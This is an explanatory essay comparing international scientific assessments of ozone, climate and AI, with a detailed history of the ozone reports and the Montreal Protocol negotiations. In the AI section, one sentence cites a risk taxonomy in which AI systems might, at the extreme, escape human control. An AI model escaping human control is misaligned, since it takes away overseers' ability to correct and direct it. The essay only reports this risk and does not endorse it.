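# How joint international scientific assessments speed up or slow down governments' learning about risk: ozone, climate and AI

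## What a joint scientific assessment is and what it is meant to do

A joint scientific assessment is a report in which experts from many countries judge the state of knowledge on a question for governments, without doing new research. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Assessments of the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out harmful ultraviolet light, began earlier, and in January 2025 the first International AI Safety Report applied the form to artificial intelligence. In each case the danger crosses borders, but the governments that would have to respond compete with one another and have reasons to doubt one another's experts. The hope is that they will accept findings from a shared group of scientists that they would not accept from each other. But experts from many countries need time to agree, and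 governments may not learn faster this way.

Scholars who study assessments use a slightly wider definition. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) define an assessment as any formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and publish it in a form useful for decisions. "Formal" means only that an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. The publication requirement excludes confidential advice, such as a private memo to a minister. The definition also includes projects that do new research, whereas the ozone, climate and AI series mainly evaluate existing research.

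That weighing of evidence distinguishes an assessment from a research paper. A laboratory reports its own measurement, and another laboratory may contradict it a month later. Assessment writers read both and judge how far to trust each. A national advisory report can do the same job, sometimes very well, but its writers answer to one government. Diplomats write a negotiated declaration, which records what their governments are willing to say together, whatever the evidence. The IPCC's summaries fall between an assessment and a declaration, since scientists draft them and government delegates then agree on every sentence.

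The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), a US review of earlier assessments, lists several things an assessment can do: establish that an issue matters, settle a scientific question that policy depends on, show the benefits of policy options, and point to new research or technical solutions. Few reports are meant to do all of this. The International AI Safety Report, for example, makes no policy recommendations.

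### Three dangers and the reports on them

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial chemicals that manufacturers once put into refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over some years they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen behind. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the chlorine comes free again and breaks up another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can repeat this cycle thousands of times. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes more skin cancer and cataracts and more damage to crops and marine life. Because CFCs last for decades and spread around the globe, no country can protect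 its own ozone by itself.

Governments commission the ozone assessments through the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, which calls for regular scientific updates to its parties (the European Union and the states bound by the treaty). The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme oversee the work, and NASA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA and the European Commission co-sponsor it. Scientists write and review the reports, and governments do not approve the wording. NOAA's *WMO/UNEP Scientific Assessments of Ozone Depletion* lists eleven editions from 1985 to 2022. The first predates the treaty, and since 1994 a new one has appeared every four years. Separate panels cover the effects of ozone loss and the technology and economics of substitutes.

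The mechanism of climate change is also simple in outline. Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which gives the energy off as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide, methane and other greenhouse gases let most of the sunlight in but absorb much of the infrared and send part of it back down. When people add to these gases, chiefly by burning coal, oil and gas, less energy leaves the planet than arrives, and the planet warms until the two balance again. How much it warms is harder to work out. A 1979 US report, which the National Academies list among the early findings, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C.

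The IPCC has assessed this research since 1988, when the same two UN bodies founded it. Its member governments decide which reports to commission and agree their outlines. Scientists, most of them nominated by governments, then write the reports without pay. According to the IPCC, governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line but accept the long report as a whole, as a "comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of the subject. An assessment cycle runs from the planning of one full report to the planning of the next. It has usually lasted five to eight years, during which the IPCC also publishes special reports on narrower subjects.

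General-purpose AI means AI systems that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code or producing images. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks by their source. People may misuse the systems for fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or making biological and chemical weapons. The systems may malfunction by being unreliable or, at the extreme, by escaping human control. Their wide use may also disturb labour markets or weaken people's ability to decide for themselves. Some of these harms have already occurred; the evidence for others is thin, though they could be severe. An assessment of AI therefore has to cover quite different claims about products that change while it is being written. It has no single mechanism to study like the chlorine reaction, which chemists can reproduce in a laboratory and then look for in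 the sky.

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 mandated the AI report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it and has final responsibility for it. More than 30 people write the text, with a secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. More than 30 countries and international bodies, including China and India, nominated the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts but does not approve them. The first two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts.

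### Belief, common text and action

People often call an assessment a success without distinguishing between three events that can happen decades apart. Officials may come to believe a finding, rival governments may write it into a common text such as a declaration or treaty preamble, and governments may act on it with a ban, a tax or a licensing rule. None of these guarantees the next, and they need not happen in that order.

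In the National Academies' account of early climate policy in the United States, 22 years passed between an official finding and a law. Ignorance of the basic finding cannot explain much of this delay. In 1965 the President's Science Advisory Committee found a sound basis for linking human activity to rising carbon dioxide and expected warming to follow. In 1978 Congress set up a national climate programme, which an official review later credited with good science but rather less on policy options. In 1985 an international conference at Villach in Austria announced a scientific consensus that warming without precedent in human history could come in the first half of the next century. Congress held hearings and then passed the Global Climate Protection Act of 1987, which only authorised two departments to develop a policy. The White House under Reagan and then under the elder Bush limited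 even that by keeping control of climate policy.

In 2023, the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared more than a year later, so it could not have led to that shared statement, though it may have sustained the idea or made it more precise. Governments can also act on a risk without believing in it. For example, a government may restrict a chemical because its own industry has a substitute to sell.

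It is hard to observe what a government believes, because ministers do not publish their private opinions and sometimes have not formed any. Official uptake is easier to date. It occurs when a government states an assessment's finding as its own view in a declaration, treaty, law or negotiating position. When governments that are rivals on the matter state the same finding in this way, they have a shared official understanding. This is a modest standard, because a government can meet it without believing the finding or acting on it.

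Clark and colleagues began with a stricter test of influence, looking for policies and behaviour that would have been different without the assessment. They gave this up as too narrow because much of the effect was indirect and slow, and went on to look for changes in beliefs, goals, institutions and the way people framed the issue. This seems right for problems that take decades, but the more kinds of change count as influence, the easier it becomes to find some. The National Academies consider it virtually impossible to separate an assessment's effect on a decision from the economic and political pressures around it.

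### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The most widely used explanation of why governments take up some reports and ignore others comes from the Global Environmental Assessment project, the research programme behind the book by Clark and colleagues. The researchers first expected a report's content, above all its scientific standing, to explain most of the difference. After a first round of case studies, they concluded that scientific standing (credibility) was only one of three conditions. Users must also find the report relevant to a decision they face (salience) and believe that the people who made it dealt fairly with their concerns (legitimacy).

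The National Academies describe what credibility, legitimacy and salience require in practice. A credible assessment needs respected experts, accepted data and methods, peer review and no obvious errors. A legitimate one needs participants from the groups with a stake in the result and a process that outsiders can inspect. A salient one needs to reach its users when they need it and in terms they understand.

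All three are judgments that users make, so governments can reach different verdicts on the same report. In one of the project's case studies, Frank Biermann examined why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had much less influence in India than in developed countries. Clark and colleagues also treat the three as thresholds. A report that falls short on any of them is unlikely to have influence, and one that meets all three may still have none. David Cash and colleagues concluded in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to put science to use do better when they increase all three at once.

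That is difficult, as an invented case shows. Two countries, Upland and Lowland, share an inland sea in which the fish are dying. Lowland blames a pesticide that Upland makes. Nearly all the toxicologists who know the compound work in Upland, several of them for the manufacturer. A report by them alone would have high credibility among scientists but hardly any legitimacy in Lowland. So the organisers add scientists nominated by Lowland, some of whom have never worked with the compound, and an extra round of comments in which both sides can object. Lowland now trusts the process. But outside reviewers find weak passages in the new chapters, and the extra round delays publication from March to October, after the two countries' ministers meet in June to set limits on the pesticide. The report has gained legitimacy but lost some credibility and most of its salience. Adding scientists can also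 improve both the science and the fairness of the process, for example if the newcomers bring catch records that Upland's experts had never seen.

The scheme has weaknesses. Clark and colleagues say they chose their cases to develop propositions, not to test them. The reasoning is also circular if the only sign that a government found a report illegitimate is that it ignored the report. Researchers can avoid this by looking for complaints about authors or procedure that the government made before anyone could know whether the report would be ignored. The project's own cases contain a rival explanation, that a well-designed report may have had influence because it came out at a good moment. Stacy VanDeveer, who studied acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe, attributed their growing influence largely to the changing politics around them and not to any change in the assessments.

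### Why governments discount a rival's report

Many scholars of international relations doubt that governments learn from foreign science at all. In their view, as Clark and colleagues summarise it, policymakers assume that other governments produce and spread information to gain an advantage. Policymakers can suspect this even when nobody has lied, as long as the conclusion would have suited the other government whatever the facts.

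Suppose Upland's minister thinks there is a 50% chance that the pesticide is killing the fish. Lowland's scientists report that it is. He thinks there is a 90% chance they would say so if it were true, but also an 80% chance if it were false, because Lowland hopes for compensation. By Bayes' rule, his confidence should rise only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. He has learned almost nothing from the report, however good it is. Now suppose that a joint panel including Upland's own toxicologists reaches the same finding, and that the minister thinks there is a 90% chance they would do so if it were true but only a 20% chance if it were false. His confidence should then rise from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

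The only difference is who signed. Upland's experts had reason to resist the finding and saw the data behind it, and they can explain it to the minister in private. This works only if he believes they had a real say. If a panel has members from fifty countries but a few rich ones supply the data and most of the authors, the other countries may see it as one more instrument of the powerful, as the sceptics cited by Clark and colleagues expect. Giving governments more say over a report also gives them more room to politicize it, which means changing, delaying or rejecting a finding because of its consequences for policy rather than because of the evidence.

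How much governments listen also depends on the subject. Clark and colleagues think states are more open to new information when they see that their own welfare depends on what other governments do. It plainly does for ozone and climate, and it does for AI if a misused system can cause harm across borders. The sceptics add that foreign science has little effect of its own where a problem touches security or major economic interests. The CFC industry was fairly small, but the fossil fuel industry is very large, and general-purpose AI attracts heavy investment and can be used in cyberattacks and possibly in weapons. On this reasoning, governments will be less receptive to the AI report than to the other two, even if its science is as good.

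## How rival national studies of ozone were replaced by one

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that CFCs would carry chlorine into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. They had not measured any loss, but based the warning on the long life of CFCs and on a chlorine chain reaction that Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had proposed a year earlier while studying rocket exhaust. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, they still had no statistically meaningful evidence of ozone loss over the middle latitudes, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), an account that Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave to the US Senate.

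Until then officials had to judge the danger mainly from calculations. Chemists measured reaction rates in the laboratory, and modellers put them into computer simulations of the stratosphere. A small change in one rate could change the forecast a lot. In Brysse's *Interview of Tony Cox* (2009), Cox, a British chemist who worked on the problem under a government contract, described two panels that reviewed the measurements, one run by NASA and the other international. They usually recommended the same rates, but where the experiments were poor each panel had to make an informed guess, and the guesses sometimes differed.

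Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA, sat on both panels. Around 1980 he noticed that at least six or seven assessments of the ozone question had come out within about two years. NASA, the US National Academy of Sciences, the British government, the European Community (EC, the forerunner of the European Union), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) had each written one. In a 1995 conversation, published as Grundmann's *Interview with Robert Watson* (2015), he said that industry and others were looking at the differences between these studies and not at what they had in common.

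Rival estimates of ozone loss did not always differ much. The European Commission (1980) reported two American estimates, both for CFC emissions that stayed at their 1975 level. NASA expected an eventual loss of between 7.5% and 29.8%, and the National Academy of Sciences expected between 5% and 28%, with 16.5% most likely. Anyone who wanted delay could have made more of the width of either range than of the difference between them, and merging the two reports would not have produced a narrower range.

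The United States restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, but its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not carry out a planned second phase. Watson gave several reasons. Some officials in the Reagan administration cared less about the environment, and the EPA was divided. A recession had stopped emissions from growing, but people thought the market had matured. Models at the time also forecast less ozone loss than ever before. Manufacturers then stopped looking for substitutes, which Watson thought set the work back by possibly a decade. He did not list rival reports among the reasons, so they can explain only part of the delay.

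There was also already an international forum. In its own history, WMO traces the treaty talks to the joint assessments it began preparing with UNEP in the late 1970s. UNEP's Co-ordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer brought government representatives and scientists together to draft statements. Cox, who attended as a technical adviser, found that countries had different reasons for preferring one wording to another. His interviewer, Keynyn Brysse, asked him about a criticism she remembered from Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone protection, that the committee met too rarely and too briefly and that no government had to accept its reports or act on them. With hindsight Cox partly agreed, but added that people then thought they had more time.

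Parson's point weakens one part of Watson's explanation, that the international process worked because it forced everyone together, since the committee was international too. Watson's assessments also had NASA's money, far more authors and more time for argument. But no government had to act on his reports either until the treaty came into force.

### Watson's design

Watson wanted one document in place of the American, British and German ones. He thought scientists who examined the same data at the same time would find they disagreed less than their separate reports suggested. The models, for instance, gave different losses for different latitudes and seasons, but all of them showed less ozone at about 40 km when modellers added chlorine and bromine. A joint report could state that common result and then the disagreements. Where more than one view remained, Watson wanted the report to include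 each of them and to inform policymakers if a large majority held one.

NASA's sponsorship was an early obstacle. Adrian Tuck, a friend of Watson's who worked for the British government, said he could not take part because it was a NASA programme. Watson asked whether Tuck could come if WMO ran it instead, and Tuck said yes. The 1981 report was therefore issued as a WMO report, produced with NASA. NASA still paid for some of the infrastructure, while most of the scientists had their travel paid for by their own governments.

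More sponsors joined for the next report. Benedick lists NASA, NOAA, the US Federal Aviation Administration, WMO, UNEP, the West German research ministry and the Commission of the European Communities. Watson also remembered the British environment department as a sponsor, but Benedick does not list it. Neither man mentions a sponsor from Japan or the Soviet Union, though any treaty would need both countries' agreement.

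Watson let the sponsors suggest names but not choose who wrote or reviewed the report, and no sponsor, including NASA, could review or censor the text. One or two hundred scientists typically wrote an assessment, and about a hundred more reviewed it. Watson called this arrangement "almost as free from politics as you can ever get an assessment" and thought it was the key to success. He was praising his own design, but the contrast with the Co-ordinating Committee, where delegations bargained over the wording, supports him.

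The change of sponsor probably brought in fewer new authors than the title page suggests. In Brysse's *Interview of Guy Brasseur* (2009), Brasseur, a Belgian modeller, estimated that only about ten people in the world were doing this kind of modelling at the start. Europeans like him had been travelling to the American east coast to write parts of NASA's assessments, and they continued to do so when WMO and UNEP became involved. The change gave European governments a report they could cite without citing NASA.

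Watson's last rule was that he would not say in public whether governments should regulate CFCs, because he thought nobody would trust the assessment if its chair had taken a position. He had no objection when individual scientists such as Rowland campaigned for controls. He remembered breaking the rule once, at a Senate hearing around the time of the Vienna Convention, the 1985 agreement on ozone research. Senator Chafee asked him directly what he thought about regulation, and he answered that there should be at least a global freeze on CFCs and perhaps a cut of about 20%. He admitted that he had based that answer on politics as well as science.

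This rule applied to public statements and did not keep Watson away from policymakers. He showed European politicians satellite charts of Antarctic ozone, and he privately believed that a treaty was necessary. A European official who distrusted the Americans could still object that the neutral chair worked for a US agency. But because Watson stayed publicly silent on regulation, such officials could not make the easier objection that he would have found a danger whatever the data showed.

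### What *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* could and could not show

Watson himself thought that only the successor to the 1981 report, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, represented the views of scientists worldwide. By Benedick's account, about 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on it for more than a year under American leadership. Its three volumes contain nearly 1,100 pages of text and 86 of references. According to the contents list reproduced in NOAA's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* (1985), the first volume covers the chemistry of the atmosphere, its movements and its heating by radiation. The second compares theory with observations of the gases involved, including those that carry chlorine. The third covers the models, the predicted ozone loss, the measured trends and the effects on climate.

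The report came out in early 1986. It covered the threat from the two main chemicals, CFC-11 and CFC-12, and identified other substances that could deplete ozone. Few diplomats probably read all three volumes, but UNEP later gave the treaty negotiators a three-page summary of the science, written by its Co-ordinating Committee and dated February 1986.

The central finding in UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986) depends on how fast emissions grow. If releases of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose by less than 1.5% a year, the models predicted a global ozone loss of less than 3% over the next 70 years. At 3% a year, they predicted a 10% loss over the same period and rapidly growing losses afterwards. The companies that reported their production had just raised it by more than 7% in one year. Since 3% growth doubles production in about 25 years, the forecast now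 depended heavily on future sales of refrigerators and foam, which atmospheric chemists could not predict.

The committee also expected the distribution of ozone to change greatly. Typical models showed losses of 30 to 70% at an altitude of 40 km, even if total ozone changed little. They also showed total losses about four times greater at the poles than at the equator. Because many of the gases last so long, ozone would take tens to hundreds of years to recover.

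The evidence from the atmosphere itself was weaker. Statisticians had found no significant trend in total ozone, which was consistent with the models, because those that included all the other gases predicted no clear change so far. Measurements at different heights suggested that the middle and upper stratosphere had lost 2 to 3% of its ozone during the 1970s, but this result depended on a correction for airborne particles. Over Antarctica, October ozone had fallen by about 40% since 1957, for reasons nobody had yet established. Benedick adds that the few measurements of harmful ultraviolet radiation at the ground showed a decrease.

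The joint report gave governments a forecast, a mechanism supported by laboratory work and an agreed list of unknowns, but it could not show that CFCs had damaged the ozone layer.

### What governments asked for in December 1986

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research, but they could not agree on any controls. Negotiations on a protocol to add controls opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986, with experts from 25 countries. UNEP gave them five documents: summaries of the science and of the likely damage, a plain-language guide to the issues, and reports from the two parts of a workshop, held in Rome and at Leesburg in the United States, on how industry used CFCs and how governments might control them. At Leesburg, UNEP recorded a complaint that few governments had answered its requests for information about their own CFCs. Governments had not pooled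 their knowledge of the chemical trade the way scientists had pooled their knowledge of the atmosphere.

UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records the opening positions. The United States proposed a freeze at about current levels, followed by scheduled cuts that might reach 95%, with regular reviews of the science and the schedule. The EC suggested only an interim limit on production of CFC-11 and CFC-12, possibly at 1986 levels, while research continued. Japan agreed that regulation was needed if the chemicals endangered future generations, but asked for rules fair and acceptable to all.

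This record contains no opening statement from the Soviet Union, but the country had influence in other ways. The head of its delegation, Vladimir Zakharov, chaired the working group of scientists that had to decide which chemicals the treaty should cover. The group agreed on CFC-11 and CFC-12, and most members wanted to add two other CFCs. They could not agree on halons, related compounds that contain bromine, put out fires and destroy ozone very efficiently. UNEP's governing council had authorised talks on fully halogenated CFCs, and the Soviet delegation held that the two main halons did not belong to that class. About half of the experts in the group thought the mandate limited them to fully halogenated CFCs.

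The same delegation also protested that West Germany had brought an official from an agency based in West Berlin. France replied on behalf of the three Western powers in the city, and West Germany called the matter political and outside the group's work. Despite the quarrel, Soviet, American and European experts worked on the list of chemicals that same week.

The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Position Paper UNEP Ozone Layer Protocol Negotiations* (1987) reported that the December session had shown general agreement on the need for international measures. The disputes were over which chemicals to control, how much to cut, how soon, and how to divide the burden. Benedick, of the same department, told the Senate that powerful governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had been in "adamant opposition" to controlling CFCs. That may be a fair description of earlier years, but it is too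 strong for the negotiation itself.

Some governments went further than the joint summary, while others wanted to wait for more findings. Norway's representative, for example, said there was scientific evidence of general ozone depletion, although the committee's text reported no significant trend in total ozone.

### Two days at Würzburg

When the negotiators met again in Vienna in February 1987, the Americans presented an EPA study of how much ozone the world would lose under different controls. The study used a single simplified model, and the other delegations could not tell how reliable it was because they had no results from other models for the same scenarios. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, later said that the Americans and Europeans had gone home with quite different forecasts. He feared that governments would use the disagreement as an excuse to do nothing.

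In Britain, meanwhile, the environment minister William Waldegrave told Parliament on 26 March 1987 that a model being developed in Cambridge would let his department make "its own independent assessments" (Hansard, 1987). A year after the joint report, governments were gradually returning to national studies. The report had settled much of the chemistry, but it had not shown what would happen under the controls they were now discussing.

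UNEP therefore called modellers to a meeting in Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April 1987. Seven experts came. Four worked in the United States, including Watson, and the others were Brasseur from Belgium, Ivar Isaksen from Norway and Geoff Jenkins from Britain. Peter Usher of UNEP chaired the meeting. Nobody came from Japan, the Soviet Union or a developing country.

Their report, UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987), sets out the procedure:

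1. UNEP chose the control options together with Winfried Lang, the Austrian chairman of the negotiations, from his draft of the treaty article on controls.
2. The EPA turned these options into nine scenarios of future emissions. They differed in the chemicals covered, the size of the cut and the share of developed countries that complied.
3. A simplified model from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California served as the workhorse for the many runs.
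4. For four of the scenarios, the experts compared its results with those of four fuller models. Three of these treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and calculated changes only with height. Isaksen's also distinguished latitudes.

The five models agreed within a factor of two. For a freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 with 80% compliance, they predicted that the world would lose between 6.1% and 10.2% of its ozone by 2050. The experts warned that this agreement did not prove the forecasts were right to within that margin. All the models treated the chemistry in similar ways, so a mistake about one reaction could shift all the forecasts together. The experts added that none of the models had yet passed an adequate test against the real atmosphere.

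They found that the choice of scenario made more difference than the choice of model. The EPA projected that under that same freeze, yearly emissions of CFC-11 would still rise from about 343 million kg in 1990 to about 990 million in 2050. Even if every developed country complied with a 50% cut, emissions would reach about 657 million kg in 2050. The growth came from developing countries and, under the freeze, also from developed countries that stayed outside the rules. A worldwide freeze at 1990 levels or below, covering the main CFCs and halons, would keep ozone loss under 2%.

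The experts were uneasy about these assumptions and asked for simpler scenarios. UNEP had six more scenarios run on the simplified model before the next negotiating session. Two of the six froze emissions in developed countries while those in developing countries grew by 3% a year. These two differed only in whether developing countries had used 25% or 10% of the world total in 1985. In its addendum of 24 April, UNEP concluded that future ozone loss depended strongly on this starting share, for which nobody had good data.

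### What the negotiators did with it

When the next session began in Geneva on 27 April, Tolba told the delegates that nobody could now oppose controls "on the ground of scientific dissent". UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) summarises his speech, which stated the modellers' result more strongly than they had. He said that each modeller had run all nine scenarios, but their report compares the five models on four. The summary does not mention their warning about untested models. Usher, who had chaired the Würzburg meeting, was more careful. He said that because the models gave similar answers within their limits, negotiators could use one representative model to test any proposal.

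Japan's representative regretted that nobody had invited his country to Würzburg and said that its expert would have to examine the report carefully. This complaint about legitimacy did not lead to a rejection. The session set up a scientific working group, again under Zakharov, which endorsed the Würzburg conclusions in general. The remaining objections were mostly about the scenarios. Representatives of the European CFC industry questioned the assumed growth and the share of CFCs that developing countries used, while an EPA representative thought some of the growth rates were too low.

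Zakharov's group also settled on a common measure, the ozone depletion potential, which is the amount of ozone a kilogram of a chemical destroys relative to a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-12 had a value of 1.0 and CFC-113, a solvent, 0.8. The provisional values for the two main halons were 3 and 10. From these figures and the tonnages, the group calculated that CFC-11 and CFC-12 caused about 70% of the predicted depletion. It advised negotiators to treat all the long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals as a single category, because industry might otherwise switch from a controlled CFC to an uncontrolled one that was just as harmful.

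The full session only took note of this advice and did not adopt it as a shared official understanding. West Germany went further, officially accepting the forecast while acknowledging its uncertainty. Its representative admitted that scientists had not strictly proved a causal link between CFC emissions and harm to health, but he said that the joint efforts of the international scientific community had produced enough evidence to justify severe limits at once.

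The EC as a whole had moved too. It now offered a freeze within two years of the treaty's entry into force and then an automatic cut of 20%. The Würzburg meeting probably did not cause this change. In December the EC had said that its ministers would discuss its position in late March, before the modellers met, and in Geneva its representative credited Lang's draft text for helping the EC to rethink. The comparison of models may still have made it harder for the EC to retreat. But the EC still limited its offer to CFC-11 and CFC-12, and it still wanted to control production, whereas the Americans wanted to control what each country used.

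Japan now accepted controls in stages, but it warned that strict measures would keep many countries from joining and asked for shared access to the technology for substitutes. The Soviet delegate wanted to agree first on a scientifically based list of chemicals and then begin at modest levels if necessary. The United States still sought to eliminate all but a few uses. Its position paper also shows commercial motives. The State Department was pleased to have deflected proposals to allocate emissions by population and national income, which would have put the country at a disadvantage, and it told its delegates to resist any revival of Canadian or Soviet alternatives.

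By the end of the week the delegations broadly agreed on a freeze for three CFCs and a first cut of 20%. *The World* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1987) reported that American experts thought this did not go far enough. Ghana complained about how few experts from developing countries were taking part, and Colombia approved the session's report only with reservations because nobody had translated the working papers into Spanish.

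### The terms of the Protocol

The argument over whether to limit production or consumption was about trade, so comparing more models could not have settled it. Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated this part of the treaty, described the problem in an oral history for ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. The EC exported about 40% of the CFCs it made. If the treaty limited only production, European companies could supply their home market by exporting less, and importing countries would bear the shortage. Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission decided over dinner that the treaty would have to limit both production and consumption. Neither was authorized to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. By Reinstein's account, Europe agreed fairly easily and the last resistance came from the EPA.

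Reinstein also qualifies Benedick's account of the two sides. Benedick complained that European company executives sat on official delegations and that his team had found an EC instruction written on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. But people from American industry sat behind Reinstein to answer technical questions. He saw the dispute partly as competition between companies that were working on substitutes, such as DuPont, and companies that had fallen behind.

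The Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, covered five CFCs and three halons. It froze developed countries' use of CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then required cuts to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below it from mid-1998. A large majority of the parties could cancel the last cut. Halons were only frozen, from 1992. Limits on production followed a similar schedule but were somewhat looser. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay compliance by ten years, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. It also required expert panels to review the evidence before the parties reconsidered the controls.

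The final cut was well above the 20% the EC had offered in April and well below the 95% the Americans had mentioned in December. Watson later recalled that the US government had already decided to push for a 50% cut, but according to the written record, its delegates had asked for much more. He and Benedick agree that the American position did not depend on the Antarctic ozone hole, whose cause scientists were still investigating when the treaty was signed.

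The Soviet Union obtained terms that had little to do with the science. In December it had objected to a draft that would bring the treaty into force 30 days after nine ratifications, and had asked for eleven ratifications and 90 days. The American position paper allowed delegates to concede this if necessary. The final text requires eleven ratifications and sets a 90-day wait if they come late. It also requires the ratifying states to account for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, which met an American demand that the large users join. The treaty included halons despite the Soviet argument about how to classify them, but its mild treatment of them suited both superpowers because, according to Reinstein, both wanted to protect military uses.

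The more valuable concession concerned the baseline year. Soviet experts had asked the negotiators to replace 1986 with the date the treaty entered into force, which would have favoured a country that was still expanding its production. The Protocol kept 1986, but Article 2, paragraph 6 allowed a developed country to add to its 1986 figure the output of factories it had begun or contracted for before the signing, if its national legislation had provided for them before 1987. The country had to finish the factories by the end of 1990 and keep its yearly consumption below 0.5 kg per person. The paragraph names no country, but its terms fit the Soviet Union, which set its industrial production in five-year plans.

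## How ozone reports were tied to a treaty's timetable

The Montreal negotiators had relied on forecasts that they expected to change. Article 6 of the Protocol therefore requires the parties to review the controls in 1990, and at least every four years after that, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, the parties must convene panels of experts, which must report within a year. The parties must hold each review, but they may leave the controls unchanged whatever the panels report.

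Article 2 made it fairly easy to act on a report. The parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and it binds every party about six months later without ratification. If the parties could not reach consensus, the 1987 text let a two-thirds majority decide, provided its members accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Tolba, the former head of UNEP, called Montreal a "start and strengthen" agreement in a 2006 conversation, as one of the writers recalls in The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*.

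### Who sits on the panels

The parties endorsed four panels in 1989, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and later merged the last two. Governments decide which panels exist, what they are for and which extra questions they should answer. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects, and Technology and Economic Assessment Panels* (1999) describes how each panel worked in its first decade.

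On the science panel, four co-chairs planned the report and who would write it, with advice from a steering group of researchers. Reviewers commented on the drafts by mail. The panel's scientists then met for a week to agree on each chapter's conclusions and settle the text of the executive summary, the part ministers were most likely to read.

The environmental effects panel had 25 members, mostly from universities and research institutes, who studied what ultraviolet light does to living things and to chemicals in the air. They wrote the chapters, reviewed each other's work and sent the whole draft to outside scientists. The technology and economics panel had 23 members from 17 countries, who oversaw standing committees on particular uses, such as foams, refrigeration and fire protection. These committees included people from industry, government and universities. The parties asked this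 panel so many questions that it began to publish every year. Together the panels produced 60 reports between 1988 and 1999, far more than a four-year schedule required.

### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont

The evidence that first led governments to go beyond the treaty's 1987 terms came from outside this system. In 1986 NASA, with WMO, UNEP and two other American agencies, had set up the Ozone Trends Panel to find out whether the world was already losing ozone. Satellite data seemed to show a rapid loss, while ground stations showed little. More than 100 scientists under Watson rechecked both records. They found the satellite trend unreliable because a plate that reflected sunlight into the instrument had degraded in orbit. They corrected calibration errors in the ground records, removed the effects of the solar cycle and of a roughly two-year cycle in tropical winds, and calculated a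 separate trend for each month. Earlier analysts had mostly assumed one trend for the whole year, which hid a loss concentrated in winter.

The panel announced its results on 15 March 1988, a day after the US Senate had voted 83 to 0 to ratify the Protocol. It found that from 1969 to 1986, average yearly ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0%, depending on the latitude, and winter ozone by 2.3 to 6.2%. The panel attributed the Antarctic ozone hole mainly to man-made chlorine, but said only that CFCs might explain some or all of the northern loss.

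DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had promised in the 1970s to stop if credible evidence showed that they were harmful. In February 1988 three senators reminded the company of this promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused to stop production, writing on 4 March that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's announcement, DuPont said it would phase out production. One of its scientists, Mack McFarland, had worked with the panel, so managers could ask a colleague how solid the result was. The prospect of selling substitutes made the decision easier, but it had already existed on 4 March. The timing is good evidence that the panel's findings changed the company's position, or at least that DuPont could no longer defend the old one in public.

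Six months later the United States asked other governments to go beyond a treaty that was not yet in force. On 26 September 1988 Lee Thomas, the EPA's head, called for a complete phase-out of CFCs and halons. EPA analysts had calculated that chlorine in the stratosphere would roughly triple by 2075 even if nearly every country joined the treaty and complied. European Community ministers agreed in March 1989 to phase out CFCs by the end of the century, and in May the governments meeting at Helsinki declared that they would do so by 2000.

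### The 1989 assessments and the London phase-outs

Governments did not get the idea of a phase-out from the panels. A UN working group had set up the panels at The Hague in October 1988, but UNEP did not circulate a draft summary of their four reports until July 1989, after the Helsinki declaration. The declaration, however, made a firm commitment only on the CFCs already in the treaty, and the delegates at Helsinki could not know whether a phase-out would be feasible by 2000 or would be enough.

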